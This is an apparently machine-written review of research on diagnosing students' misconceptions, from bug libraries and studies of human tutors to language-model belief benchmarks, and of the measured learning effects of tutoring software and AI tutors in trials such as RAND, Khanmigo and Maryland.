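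Gaps in the library affected real diagnoses. VanLehn reports that when researchers added bugs that a theory had predicted and reanalysed students' old tests, some of the answers fitted the new bugs much better. The earlier diagnoses of those students must therefore have been incomplete or wrong.

Each new subject also needs its own library of bugs. Similar studies found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

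### Errors that change from one test to the next

Brown and VanLehn had assumed that a bug in a student's arithmetic would be as stable as a bug in a computer program. They write that they first reacted to contrary evidence with "shock and disbelief". Some students made systematic errors on one test and different but equally systematic errors on another a few days later, a change Brown and VanLehn call bug migration. Others switched between bugs during a single test, and some kept the same bug for months.

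Brown and VanLehn's explanation is that students improvise. A student who never learned to borrow from zero, or has forgotten how, reaches a point where the next step looks impossible. A computer program would stop there, but the student carries on, perhaps by skipping the step or borrowing from a different column. Brown and VanLehn call this a repair. The student may remember the repair for months, use it only until the end of the test, or invent a new one the next time they get stuck. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, a summary of the theory, quotes VanLehn's later view that the student's underlying procedure is stable but incomplete, and that bugs change because the student chooses different repairs.

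The evidence for this account is limited. Brown and VanLehn call their evidence of bug migration between tests anecdotal. They examined a small part of their data by hand and found only a few cases of students switching bugs within a test. They do not report what share of students changed bugs. The strict form of their theory generated only just under a quarter of the 89 bugs they had catalogued. Still, in 1983 VanLehn again reported that bugs appear and disappear over short periods, often without any teaching in between.

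If the explanation is right, a missing conception can outlast the misconception that the student uses in its place. A learner model that stores "takes the smaller digit from the larger" might be out of date within days, while "does not know what to do when the top digit is smaller" would still be true.

Other bugs look more like settled beliefs. In a sample of 375 students with bugs, six always borrowed from the leftmost column, which gives 166 instead of 256 for 365 − 109. VanLehn traces this to lessons that introduce borrowing with two-column problems only. In those problems, the leftmost column is also the next column to the left, so students can't tell from the examples which rule is right, and some learn the wrong one.

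### What human tutors notice

A human tutor can watch a student's face, ask questions and draw on years of experience with the subject, so we could reasonably expect much better diagnosis. Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997) tested this in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, with 11 undergraduates who tutored 22 eighth-grade pupils on the human circulatory system. Each tutor taught one pupil however they liked. With a second pupil, the tutor could only prompt the pupil to explain the material, without giving any information about it. Twice in each session, the pupil drew and explained the path of the blood, while the tutor drew and described what they thought the pupil believed.

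Equipment failures left 15 usable pairs. The researchers compared the drawings and explanations with a list of 38 pieces of knowledge, of which the pupils lacked 46%. Tutors recognised 63% of these gaps but detected only 7% of the false ideas that pupils showed. In the ordinary tutoring sessions, they detected none of the false ideas.

Jeong and colleagues also sorted each pupil's whole account into one of seven common models of the circulation. Tutors identified the pupil's model 82% of the time when it was correct and 15% of the time when it was not. The 82% is weak evidence that tutors could tell what pupils believed, because a tutor who always assumed the pupil was right would score 100% on those cases. The tutors came close to doing that, attributing the correct model of the circulation to the pupil in 77% of all cases and in every case in the ordinary sessions. Jeong and colleagues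 conclude that the tutors seemed to assume pupils knew whatever they had been told.

Tutors did somewhat better in the sessions with prompts, where they detected 13% of the false ideas, but these sessions always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The sample was tiny, with only five pairs from ordinary tutoring. The same three researchers later recoded data from an earlier tutoring study and similarly found that tutors could judge how much of the correct account a student understood but were very poor at recognising a student's alternative account.

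Professional experience seems to help with only part of the task. In a comparison on the same topic, 21 teachers were more accurate than 25 student tutors at judging how many concepts a pupil understood and which ones. Both groups did poorly at identifying the pupil's mental model, though the teachers were more aware of their difficulty. By the end of the session, all the tutors assumed their pupil had the correct model.

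### "Do you understand?"

Tutors often check whether students understand by asking them directly. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, studied how much the replies reveal. Three graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates on difficult topics in a research methods course, and the researchers analysed transcripts of 44 sessions. About a third of the tutors' questions were along the lines of "Do you understand?" Students said yes to 57% of these questions and no to 7%, and didn't answer the rest.

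How often a student said yes had almost no relation to their exam score (a correlation of 0.07). Students who said no more often tended to score higher (0.42), probably because stronger students were better at noticing what they had not understood. Students' answers about the subject were more informative than either, and those with a larger share of vague, wrong or missing answers tended to score lower (−0.52).

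Person and colleagues suggest that some students said yes out of politeness, since admitting confusion might sound like criticism of the tutor's explanation. Others may have thought they understood. The researchers did not check whether each "yes" was true, and their data can't separate these explanations. Only a tenth of the exam questions covered material from the sessions, so the scores reflect how good the students were at the course in general. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat "yes" as evidence of understanding.

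The tutors' other questions also made errors harder to find. Sixty per cent of all their questions needed only a word or short phrase in reply, and a student can often answer such a question correctly without revealing a mistaken idea.

### Can language models report a stated belief?

A language model has an easier task when the user states the belief outright. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Belief in the Machine* with a benchmark called KaBLE. They collected 500 true statements from reference works and changed them slightly to produce 500 false ones, such as "QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994" (it was Japan). They put each statement into 13 question templates, for a total of 13,000 questions.

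One template, which Nguyen and Salim also used, is "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The fifteen models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly answered yes 92.1% of the time when X was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When the false belief was someone else's, as in "James believes that X" or "Mary believes that X", they answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The models could therefore separate belief from truth in many cases, but often failed to do so for the person they were talking to.

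These models are now old. The newer open-weight models in Nguyen and Salim's study had the same weakness, but neither study covers the strongest assistants of late 2026, which may rarely make this mistake.

Even a perfect score on KaBLE would show only that a model can report a belief it has just read. The task for Debuggy and the human tutors was harder, because students do not state their misconceptions. A student with the smaller-from-larger bug writes 176 and thinks the answer is correct.

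### Storing the belief behind each wrong answer

A teacher can write down this missing information for a language model to use. Jin, Dass and Goel (2026) took this approach in *From Explanation to Diagnosis* with Ivy, an AI coach in a graduate course on AI at Georgia Tech. For each wrong option in a multiple-choice quiz, Ivy stores a short statement of the false belief or missing knowledge behind it, the type of error, and advice on how to respond. When a student picks that option, Ivy retrieves the record and a language model uses it to write feedback.

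Jin and colleagues tried this on nine questions with 22 wrong answers. Ivy found a matching record for every answer, but the answers came from the same questions that the records covered. This result measures retrieval and does not show that a student who chose an option would hold the belief in its record. No students took part. Expert raters found that the records made the feedback more specific. On a scale from 0 to 2, feedback with the records averaged 1.50 for addressing the particular misconception, compared with 0.95 for feedback without them. The study did not test whether such feedback helps students learn.

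Ivy is in effect a bug library with one entry for each wrong answer. It has the same weakness as Debuggy's library, because a student may choose an option for a reason the instructor did not think of. Jin and colleagues plan to extend Ivy to free-form answers, where it would have to infer the type of error from the student's own reasoning.

### Learning misconceptions from generated errors

Developers could also train a language model on students' mistakes, so that it learns the errors without a teacher describing each one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, studied this with software that generates algebra problems along with correct and faulty solutions. The faulty solutions can show any of 20 documented misconceptions, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(x + 4) becomes 3x + 4. The researchers trained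 three small models, with about four to eight billion parameters, until they could solve at least 90% of the problems correctly, and then trained them on faulty solutions.

When the faulty solutions all contained the same misconception, the models learned it but also became worse at solving problems, including types where the misconception does not apply. The aim was to imitate a student with one specific false belief, but the models had learned to make mistakes more generally. Mixing in correct solutions largely fixed this. For most misconceptions, as little as one correct example for every four faulty ones let a model reproduce the error where the misconception applies and solve other types of problem correctly.

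By contrast, when the models were trained on ten misconceptions together with enough examples, they learned to reproduce the errors, and their accuracy at solving problems correctly rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helped the models distinguish faulty reasoning from correct reasoning, but they did not test this explanation. With 80 examples per misconception, the models learned only one of the ten to the researchers' standard of 90% accuracy. A single class would produce far too few examples, particularly of rare errors.

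The models also needed training examples that included intermediate steps. When Liu and colleagues trained them on wrong final answers alone, they reproduced the intended misconception less than 30% of the time, even with up to 1,600 examples. VanLehn's point about bandwidth applies here too. Chat records contain few intermediate steps, which is a serious obstacle to learning users' misconceptions from them.

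These results concern imitation, and a model that can produce an error on request may still fail to recognise it in a student's work. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which language models struggled to identify the flawed steps behind wrong answers. They also cite a 2024 finding that training language models on student dialogues damaged their factual knowledge and reasoning. An assistant could avoid this risk by keeping its user's false beliefs in a separate record instead of training the network on them.

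### From what a user says to what a user believes

All of these methods infer a belief from something that a person says, writes or selects, and the inference can fail even when the words are clear. In KaBLE, for example, the false statements are sentences that the researchers deliberately altered, so nobody involved believed them. An assistant that recorded every "I believe" in the benchmark would conclude that its user held hundreds of false beliefs, when the user was only testing it. Suzgun and colleagues allow for some doubt in one template, "Do I really believe that X?", for which they accept both "yes" and "undeterminable" as correct answers.

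Guessing causes a similar problem. Suppose a quiz question has four options and 30% of students guess evenly among them. Another 30% always choose one wrong option because they hold the misconception behind it. Another 7.5% of students choose that option by guessing, so 80% of the students who pick it hold the misconception. If only 3% of students held the misconception, the figure would drop to 29%. Ivy would retrieve the same belief for every student who picks that option. The chance that a student holds a belief, given their words or answer, therefore depends on how common the belief is.

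People can also form a belief only because someone asked for it. If an assistant asks a user why antibiotics would help with a cold, the user may make up a reason on the spot, much as a student improvises when stuck on a subtraction problem. The user may no longer believe that reason by the next conversation. And a user who replies "yes, that makes sense" to a correction may just be being polite, like the students in Person and colleagues' study.

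A tutor can also misread a person by mistaking their goal. The program West coached players of a board game in which each move required some arithmetic. It estimated which skills a player lacked by comparing their moves with an expert's, which assumed that the player wanted to win. VanLehn recounts that some players cared only about bumping their opponent's piece as often as possible. Their play looked inconsistent because they seemed to use a skill on some turns and miss it on others. West handled this by reanalysing the whole game under each of a list of other possible goals, and it adopted a goal if that removed most of the inconsistency.

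An assistant's users have many more aims than West's players, and the assistant may also misjudge those aims. Someone who writes "antibiotics will clear up my cold" may be quoting a relative, translating a leaflet, writing dialogue for a character or making a joke. Quotation is easiest to handle when the user names the source, as in "my mother says", and the KaBLE results suggest that models handle a third person's beliefs better than the user's own. A pasted paragraph may not name its source. Tutoring research provides little evidence about jokes or quotations, because students have few opportunities for either in a subtraction test.

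The most useful technique from this research is to choose the next question so that different explanations of a student's answers lead to different responses. IDebuggy, a version of Debuggy, did this with subtraction. It took all the diagnoses that fitted a student's answers so far and tried to construct a problem that would have a different answer under each one. An assistant could tell the user with the cold that a virus causes flu, then ask whether antibiotics would also work against flu. A user who says yes probably thinks that antibiotics kill viruses, while one who says no may think that bacteria cause colds. The question also gives a user who was joking or quoting a chance to say so.

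## How much do students learn from tutoring systems?

Students usually learn more with a tutoring system than without one, but how much more depends heavily on who wrote the test and what the comparison group did. The typical effect size is around 0.7 on tests that researchers write to match the software, but usually between 0.1 and 0.2 on standardised tests. Tutors built on language models have been studied for less time and with more mixed results, and in some trials students with access to one did worse than students without it.

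### Bloom's two standard deviations

For decades, developers of tutoring software aimed to match a result from *The 2 Sigma Problem*, a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom drew on experiments by two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who compared ordinary classes with mastery learning, taught either in a class or by a human tutor. The average student in a mastery class scored about one standard deviation above the average of the ordinary classes, and the average tutored student scored about two standard deviations above it. Bloom challenged researchers to find a way of teaching whole classes that worked as well as tutoring.

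Later research has not supported it as an estimate of what tutoring does in general. The experiments lasted only a few weeks and tested students on exactly what they had just studied. VanLehn also pointed out in 2011 that the tutored students had to score 90% on a unit's quiz before moving on, compared with 80% in the mastery classes, so part of the tutors' apparent advantage may have come from the higher threshold.

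Randomised evaluations of human tutoring give a much lower average effect, roughly 0.3 standard deviations according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). That is still among the largest effects of any schooling programme, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Vanacore and colleagues add that many tutoring programmes become less effective as they grow, apparently because they struggle to maintain the quality of the tutoring.

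### Reviews of the older software

VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, classified tutoring software by how often it responds. When a student solves 2x + 5 = 17, answer-based software responds only to the final value of x, while step-based software responds to every line. VanLehn expected human tutors to do best, since they can respond to anything a student says. Students with human tutors outperformed students with no tutoring by about 0.8 standard deviations, but students using step-based software did almost as well. Human tutors rarely notice what a student wrongly believes, which makes this result less surprising.

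Two later meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, covered more of the literature. Ma and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, sorted 107 results by what the comparison group did. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reviewed 50 controlled evaluations and grouped them by type of test.

| Review | What it compared | Approximate effect size |
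|---|---|---|
| VanLehn | Human tutoring with no tutoring | 0.8 |
| VanLehn | Step-based software with no tutoring | 0.75 |
| VanLehn | Answer-based software with no tutoring | 0.3 |
| Ma and colleagues | Tutoring systems with teacher-led classes | 0.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | Tutoring systems with other teaching software | 0.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | Tutoring systems with textbooks or workbooks | 0.35 |
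| Ma and colleagues | Tutoring systems with one-to-one human tutoring | No reliable difference |
| Kulik and Fletcher | Tutoring systems with conventional teaching, on tests written for the study | 0.7 |
| Kulik and Fletcher | The same, on standardised tests | 0.1 |

Among the rows that compare software with ordinary teaching, the last two differ the most. A test written for the study, often by the tutor's own developers, covers what the software taught and may use the same notation and types of problem. A standardised test covers a whole year's syllabus, and the software may have taught only part of it. A student could learn a topic thoroughly and gain very little on a test that barely mentions it, so the smaller figure is not necessarily the more accurate one. But a school that buys the software to raise its students' general attainment should expect a gain much closer to 0.1 than to 0.7.

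Oreopoulos and Low give a range of effect sizes from 0.05 to 0.20 for field experiments with mathematics practice software. Citing Kulik and Fletcher, they describe the results for tutoring systems as comparable. That range matches Kulik and Fletcher's figure for standardised tests but not their overall median of about 0.66.

### The RAND trial

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran the most demanding test of the older software. In *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2014), John Pane and colleagues evaluated the commercial successor to the Carnegie Mellon algebra tutor in 147 middle and high schools across seven American states. They randomly assigned about half the schools to a curriculum that combined the software with a textbook and classroom lessons, while the others kept their existing algebra courses. Students in both groups took a standardised algebra test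 at the end of the year.

In the first year, the new curriculum had no significant effect, and the estimate for high schools was slightly negative. In the second year, with a new group of students, high schools that used it gained about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The estimate for middle schools was similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

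The software changed little between the two years, so the improvement may have come from teachers' extra year of experience with it, though the trial did not test this explanation. A school that ran a one-year pilot would probably have concluded that the curriculum didn't work. The trial also evaluated the textbook, lessons and software together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the learner model.

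### Practice scores and exam scores

Unlike the algebra tutor, a language model can solve whatever problem a student pastes in, so students can produce correct work without learning how to do it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured the effect in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye.

The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions over a semester. One group had no AI. Another used GPT Base, a standard chat interface to the language model GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions to give hints and withhold answers, plus guidance from teachers on each problem. All three groups then took exams without help.

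| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Unaided exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative to the average score of the group without AI. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have seemed a great success. In the exams, however, students who had practised with GPT Base scored lower than those who had practised without AI. GPT Tutor's guardrails prevented this loss, but students who had practised with it showed no detectable gain over the group without AI.

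Other researchers have found the same gap. A November 2026 review of the field by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for Stanford's SCALE Initiative describes a semester-long trial with 155 American university students (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Early access to an AI tutor raised their homework scores but had no significant effect on their unaided exam scores. In a much larger study without random assignment, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, comparing text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems.

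### Two years of Khanmigo

Khanmigo is an AI tutor that Khan Academy, a non-profit provider of online lessons, launched in 2023. It answers with questions and hints instead of solutions. Oreopoulos and Low tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They believe this is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in state schools.

The district already gave students who were behind in mathematics a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other year groups carried on as before. In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison sessions also used practice software, so the trial mostly compared Khan Academy with a mixture of other software and small-group teaching. The outcome measure was a standardised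 test that the district already used.

Students in the chosen year groups gained about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second. This looks like the pattern in the RAND trial, but here the difference between the two years was not statistically significant.

These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions, many because their scores had improved. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 for a student who took part for the whole second year. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasised this number in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The estimate assumes that students benefit only while they are attending, and it would be too high if those who left kept some of their gains.

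The estimate also covers the whole programme, most of which was ordinary practice. Students spent about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, and each hour of practice over the year came with a gain of about 0.007 standard deviations. Eames and colleagues (2026) had earlier estimated the gain from Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo at 0.005 per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. The Tennessee result falls between the two, so practice alone could account for it.

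Students' messages in the second year suggest why Khanmigo may have added so little. Although 96% of students messaged it at least once, the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. Of the messages sent during exercises, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer, and 9% were off-topic. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

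A tutor that asks short questions will get short answers, so bare answers are not necessarily a sign of laziness. But they gave Khanmigo very little evidence of what a student was thinking. In VanLehn's terms, these conversations had low bandwidth, even though students could have typed anything. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, and the share of exercises in which students sent a message did not detectably change.

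### A university tutor and lower grades

The most negative recent result comes from the University of Maryland, which built its own AI study assistant and tested it before offering it to all 40,000 students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 2,379 undergraduates. In autumn 2025, the researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses, which ranged from English to biology.

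*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared classes taking the same course with and without access to an AI tutor. In classes with access, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower, and participation in the university's online learning system was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated harm to grades was greater for students whose parents had not been to university. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor drew students away from other learning activities.

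This explanation would require implausibly large losses because few students used the assistant. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, puts the figure at just 15% of students in the study. If access harmed only the students who used it, and 15% of those with access did, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations for the average to fall by 0.37. If the 15% is a share of all students, including those in classes without access, then about 30% of those with access used the assistant, and each would still have had to lose more than one standard deviation.

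Something else must explain much of the drop. Instructors may have taught differently or offered less help once their course had an assistant. Part of the difference may also be chance. The researchers assigned instructors, not students, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in one group could shift the average. In an earlier draft, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu and colleagues included all the courses and estimated a 0.29 drop in grades, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participation fell by a similar amount in both comparisons, so that result is firmer.

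The trial gives good reason not to assume that offering an AI tutor is harmless, but it is much weaker evidence that talking to one makes students learn less. The university has held back the wider release.

### The wider evidence

Walker and colleagues' review covers 52 papers that met their standard for causal evidence, up from 20 in March 2026. Forty-two of the 52 are about tools for students. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI tends to help more as a study aid than as a way of getting assignments done, but that neither use has consistent effects. Most of the new studies took place in universities, many lasted a single session, and only five of those on student tools were in American schools. None shows whether gains last over the long term.

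The economist David Deming reached a more optimistic conclusion from an overlapping literature. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), he counted 49 broadly positive studies out of 75, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Researchers may be more likely to publish positive results, so he also checked the 14 studies with verifiably preregistered plans. Nine of those were positive, almost the same proportion. This is reassuring, although 14 is a small number. The count also gives a 20-minute experiment the same weight as a two-year trial and doesn't measure how large the effects were.

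Pooled averages for AI in education deserve more suspicion. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that an audit of 39 such meta-analyses, all favourable, found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Sawchuk (2026) reports a similar verdict in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*. The individual trials are more informative, and four differences between them explain much of the disagreement.

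### Whether students use the tutor

As a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use educational software as its developers recommend, which education researchers call the "five-percent problem". Barshay describes Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle-school students. Half of them solved at least two problems a week with it, which is unusually good, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

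Low use weakens a trial and makes comparisons between heavy and light users misleading. Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a standardised test than similar students who used it less. They may have been more motivated, and might have scored higher even without Goblins.

The trials with large gains mostly avoided this problem by building the tutor into lessons. In Ghana, students used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works through WhatsApp, in two school sessions a week. Oreopoulos and Low report that these students' scores grew by about 0.36 standard deviations more than other students' scores. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) concluded from an experiment with Khan Academy in India that the main obstacle was the lack of school structures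 to ensure steady use, not the technology or the content.

However, more use does not guarantee more learning. When Robinson and colleagues (2026) assigned people to encourage American primary-school pupils to use an adaptive reading platform, the pupils used it more, but their scores did not rise.

### Whether the tutor does the work

Studies since March 2026 suggest that it is too simple to say a tutor should withhold answers, which was the natural conclusion after Bastani and colleagues' trial. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review from that month (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), had found tools with such guardrails more promising than general chatbots.

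Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American college students one of two kinds of AI feedback on practice tasks. Some immediately received the correct answer with an explanation, while others received encouragement and hints first. The students who got the answer immediately scored higher on the later test, even though the others reported more mental effort. Fütterer and colleagues (2026) added prompts about learning strategies to a chatbot for German school students and found no improvement over the standard version.

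Walker and colleagues point out that the hints in the Turkish trial came from teachers, while those in Cao's experiment came from the AI, so their quality may have differed. The results probably also differed because Cao's students received the answer as feedback on their work, whereas a student with GPT Base could ask for the solution before trying anything. Students may learn very little from an explained answer unless they have just attempted the problem.

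An experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) fits this account. They had 211 American undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately afterwards and a week later. The gains lasted better for students who mainly asked the AI for explanations than for those who mainly had it draft their essay. The latter group's improvement in writing disappeared when they wrote without AI. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

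### What the comparison group did

A tutor can look effective because it was compared with a poor alternative. Rotter and colleagues (2026) gave 105 students in Spain three reading tasks. One group could use a chatbot whenever they wanted, another could use one only when software made it available, and a third had none. Students with the timed chatbot scored better than those with unlimited access, but not significantly better than those with no chatbot. GPT Tutor likewise looks excellent compared with GPT Base but makes no visible difference compared with ordinary practice. Taneja and colleagues (2026) found that a biology tutor with pictures beat a text-only tutor but did not beat searching a textbook.

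The largest recent school trial with a clear gain involved 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Google's Gemini Guided Learning in half of their mathematics lessons. Students worked in pairs towards objectives the teacher set, then discussed the material as a class. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with students who had standard lessons, and stronger students gained more. That is about three times the second-year estimate in Tennessee, but the comparison is hardly fair, because many students in the Tennessee comparison group already had adaptive software and small-group teaching, whereas the alternative in Sierra Leone was conventional teaching. The new lessons in Sierra Leone also involved pair work and discussion.

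Some trials use an even higher standard, comparing the system with a human tutor. In a British trial by the LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025), some students received pre-written hints, while others messaged either a human tutor or an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before they were sent. Students with the AI did at least as well as those with a human tutor. This is a strong result for supervised AI, but this comparison alone does not show how much students learned from either.

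### What the test measured

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports the most striking positive result, from a Harvard physics course in 2023. Students learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a well-run interactive class, in random order. Their learning gains were roughly twice as large with the tutor, and they took less time, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. But the experiment covered only two lessons and fewer than 200 students at a very selective university, and the test came immediately afterwards. It is closer to Bloom's experiments than to the RAND trial, so the same caution applies to its effect size.

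Testing students later can change the result. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation about AI, some with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT group finished in 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for the other group, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) had 6,997 American middle-school students practise mathematics with or without an AI tutor and tested them about a week later. The tutor slowed students down, so they completed fewer questions, and it did not improve their overall results. It helped with one practised question, but only for students who had to reach a mastery standard before moving on.

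Results can differ even between two standardised tests. Schechter and colleagues (2025) compared sixth-grade students in 13 American schools who used Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing, with similar students who did not. The Coursemojo students scored higher on their state's reading test, but the two groups' reading scores did not differ significantly on MAP, the test that the Tennessee district used for mathematics.

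Students' opinions can't replace any of these tests. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 pupils in England, aged 14 and 15, study two passages by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. Pupils understood and remembered least when they used only the chatbot, yet they preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. People who feel that an assistant has corrected their beliefs may be just as mistaken, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal it.

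## How much of the gain comes from modelling the learner?

The learner model probably accounts for a modest part of the gain, although few experiments have isolated it. A tutoring system also gives students practice problems, feedback and hints, so a trial of the whole system can't show which part raised their scores. Corbett and colleagues make this point about their own mathematics courses, which differed from the comparison courses in their objectives and classroom teaching as well as their software. To measure what the learner model contributes, researchers need to compare two versions of the same teaching, only one of which uses the model.

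### Correcting the error or reteaching the method

In 1989, Derek Sleeman and colleagues reported three studies of this kind in high-school algebra, with human tutors. Nicolson (1992) describes the comparison in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*. Some students got what the researchers called model-based remediation, in which the tutor identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong. Others got reteaching, in which the tutor ignored the type of error and explained the correct procedure. A control group got no help with their mistakes.

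Suppose a student goes from 2x = 12 to x = 10. A tutor using model-based remediation might explain that the student subtracted 2, which doesn't undo a multiplication, and then show how to divide both sides by 2. A tutor who reteaches would only show the division.

Both kinds of help worked better than none, and they worked equally well. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that ordinary teaching software would be as effective as an intelligent tutoring system for teaching mainly rules and procedures. Their studies could have missed a small advantage, because variation among human tutors makes such differences hard to detect. But the result is evidence against the assumption that a tutor must understand an error to correct it.

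Software also has to diagnose a student's error before it can use the diagnosis. *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) describes how an algebra tutor called PIXIE tried to do this. PIXIE worked out in advance the answers that different combinations of correct and faulty rules would produce. If a student's wrong answer matched one of these, PIXIE displayed the faulty steps and asked whether the student had worked that way. If the student said yes, PIXIE commented on the error and then showed the correct method. If the student said no, or if nothing matched, PIXIE just retaught the problem.

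Several faulty methods often matched the same answer. The designers programmed PIXIE to set problems that would tell these methods apart, but Moore and Sleeman point out that some methods agree whatever the numbers are. The two faulty routes from 2x + 5 = 17 to x = 10 are an example. Subtracting 2 from 12 amounts to (17 − 5) − 2, and adding the 2 and the 5 amounts to 17 − (2 + 5), so they agree on every equation of this form.

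A later version of PIXIE therefore also checked the student's intermediate lines. If more than one candidate method still fit, it asked the student to redo the problem showing more working, and then displayed the remaining candidates one after another. Moore and Sleeman admit that this could be onerous for students to read, and that students often said "no" to the method PIXIE displayed. If the 1989 results apply to PIXIE too, a successful diagnosis would have helped students no more than reteaching.

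### A subtraction tutor with and without diagnosis

Nicolson got a more favourable result with SUMIT, an arithmetic practice program that could diagnose up to 20 bugs in each of the four operations. A class of nine-year-olds took a written subtraction test, and Nicolson divided them into two groups with similar scores. Each child then had two 30-minute sessions with SUMIT, with its diagnosis switched on for one group and off for the other. Afterwards, both groups took an equivalent written test.

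Scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations in the group with diagnosis and 0.30 in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with diagnosis did get rid of significantly more bugs, in an analysis that left out children who scored 29 or 30 out of 30 on the first test. Nicolson notes that a few weak children accounted for most of the advantage, including one whose score rose from 5 to 30.

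Nicolson suggests several reasons why diagnosis might have helped here but not in algebra. SUMIT's messages were very short, whereas model-based remediation was lengthy and left less time for teaching the correct method. Stronger students may also need diagnosis less, because many of their errors are slips that they can correct once they know something is wrong. Weaker children who hear only that an answer is wrong may invent a faulty repair.

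However, the two versions of SUMIT differed in how soon they gave help as well as in diagnosis. When a child missed a carry in an addition problem, for example, the diagnostic version immediately responded with "Remember to add in the 1 you've carried from the units". The other version sounded a warning tone and displayed "Bad luck, please try again". It gave help only if the child asked for it or made three errors on the same problem.

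The message about the carry also describes the correct next step, which software can display without knowing why the child went wrong. A fairer test would compare SUMIT's diagnostic messages with immediate reminders of the correct step. Without that comparison, Nicolson's result supports immediate, specific help as much as it supports diagnosis.

### More practice or better-chosen practice?

Tutors also use the learner model to decide how much practice each student gets, and the results for this use look better. The 25 Lisp students whose test scores Corbett and Anderson tried to forecast were given extra practice to reach the mastery threshold, while a comparison group of 21 did only the 38 required problems. Corbett and colleagues report that 56% of the first group got at least 90% correct, compared with 24% of the second.

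That is 14 students against 5. With groups this small, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 5 to 59 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

The students in the first group also did 29 more problems on average, which is 76% more practice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of targeting the practice from the effect of having more of it. A third group in which every student did 29 extra problems, regardless of the learner model's estimates, could have separated the two. If that group had done as well as the first, extra practice would explain the whole gain. The study doesn't measure how much targeting helps, but there is good reason to expect it to help, since a fixed number of extra problems is too many for some students and too few for others.

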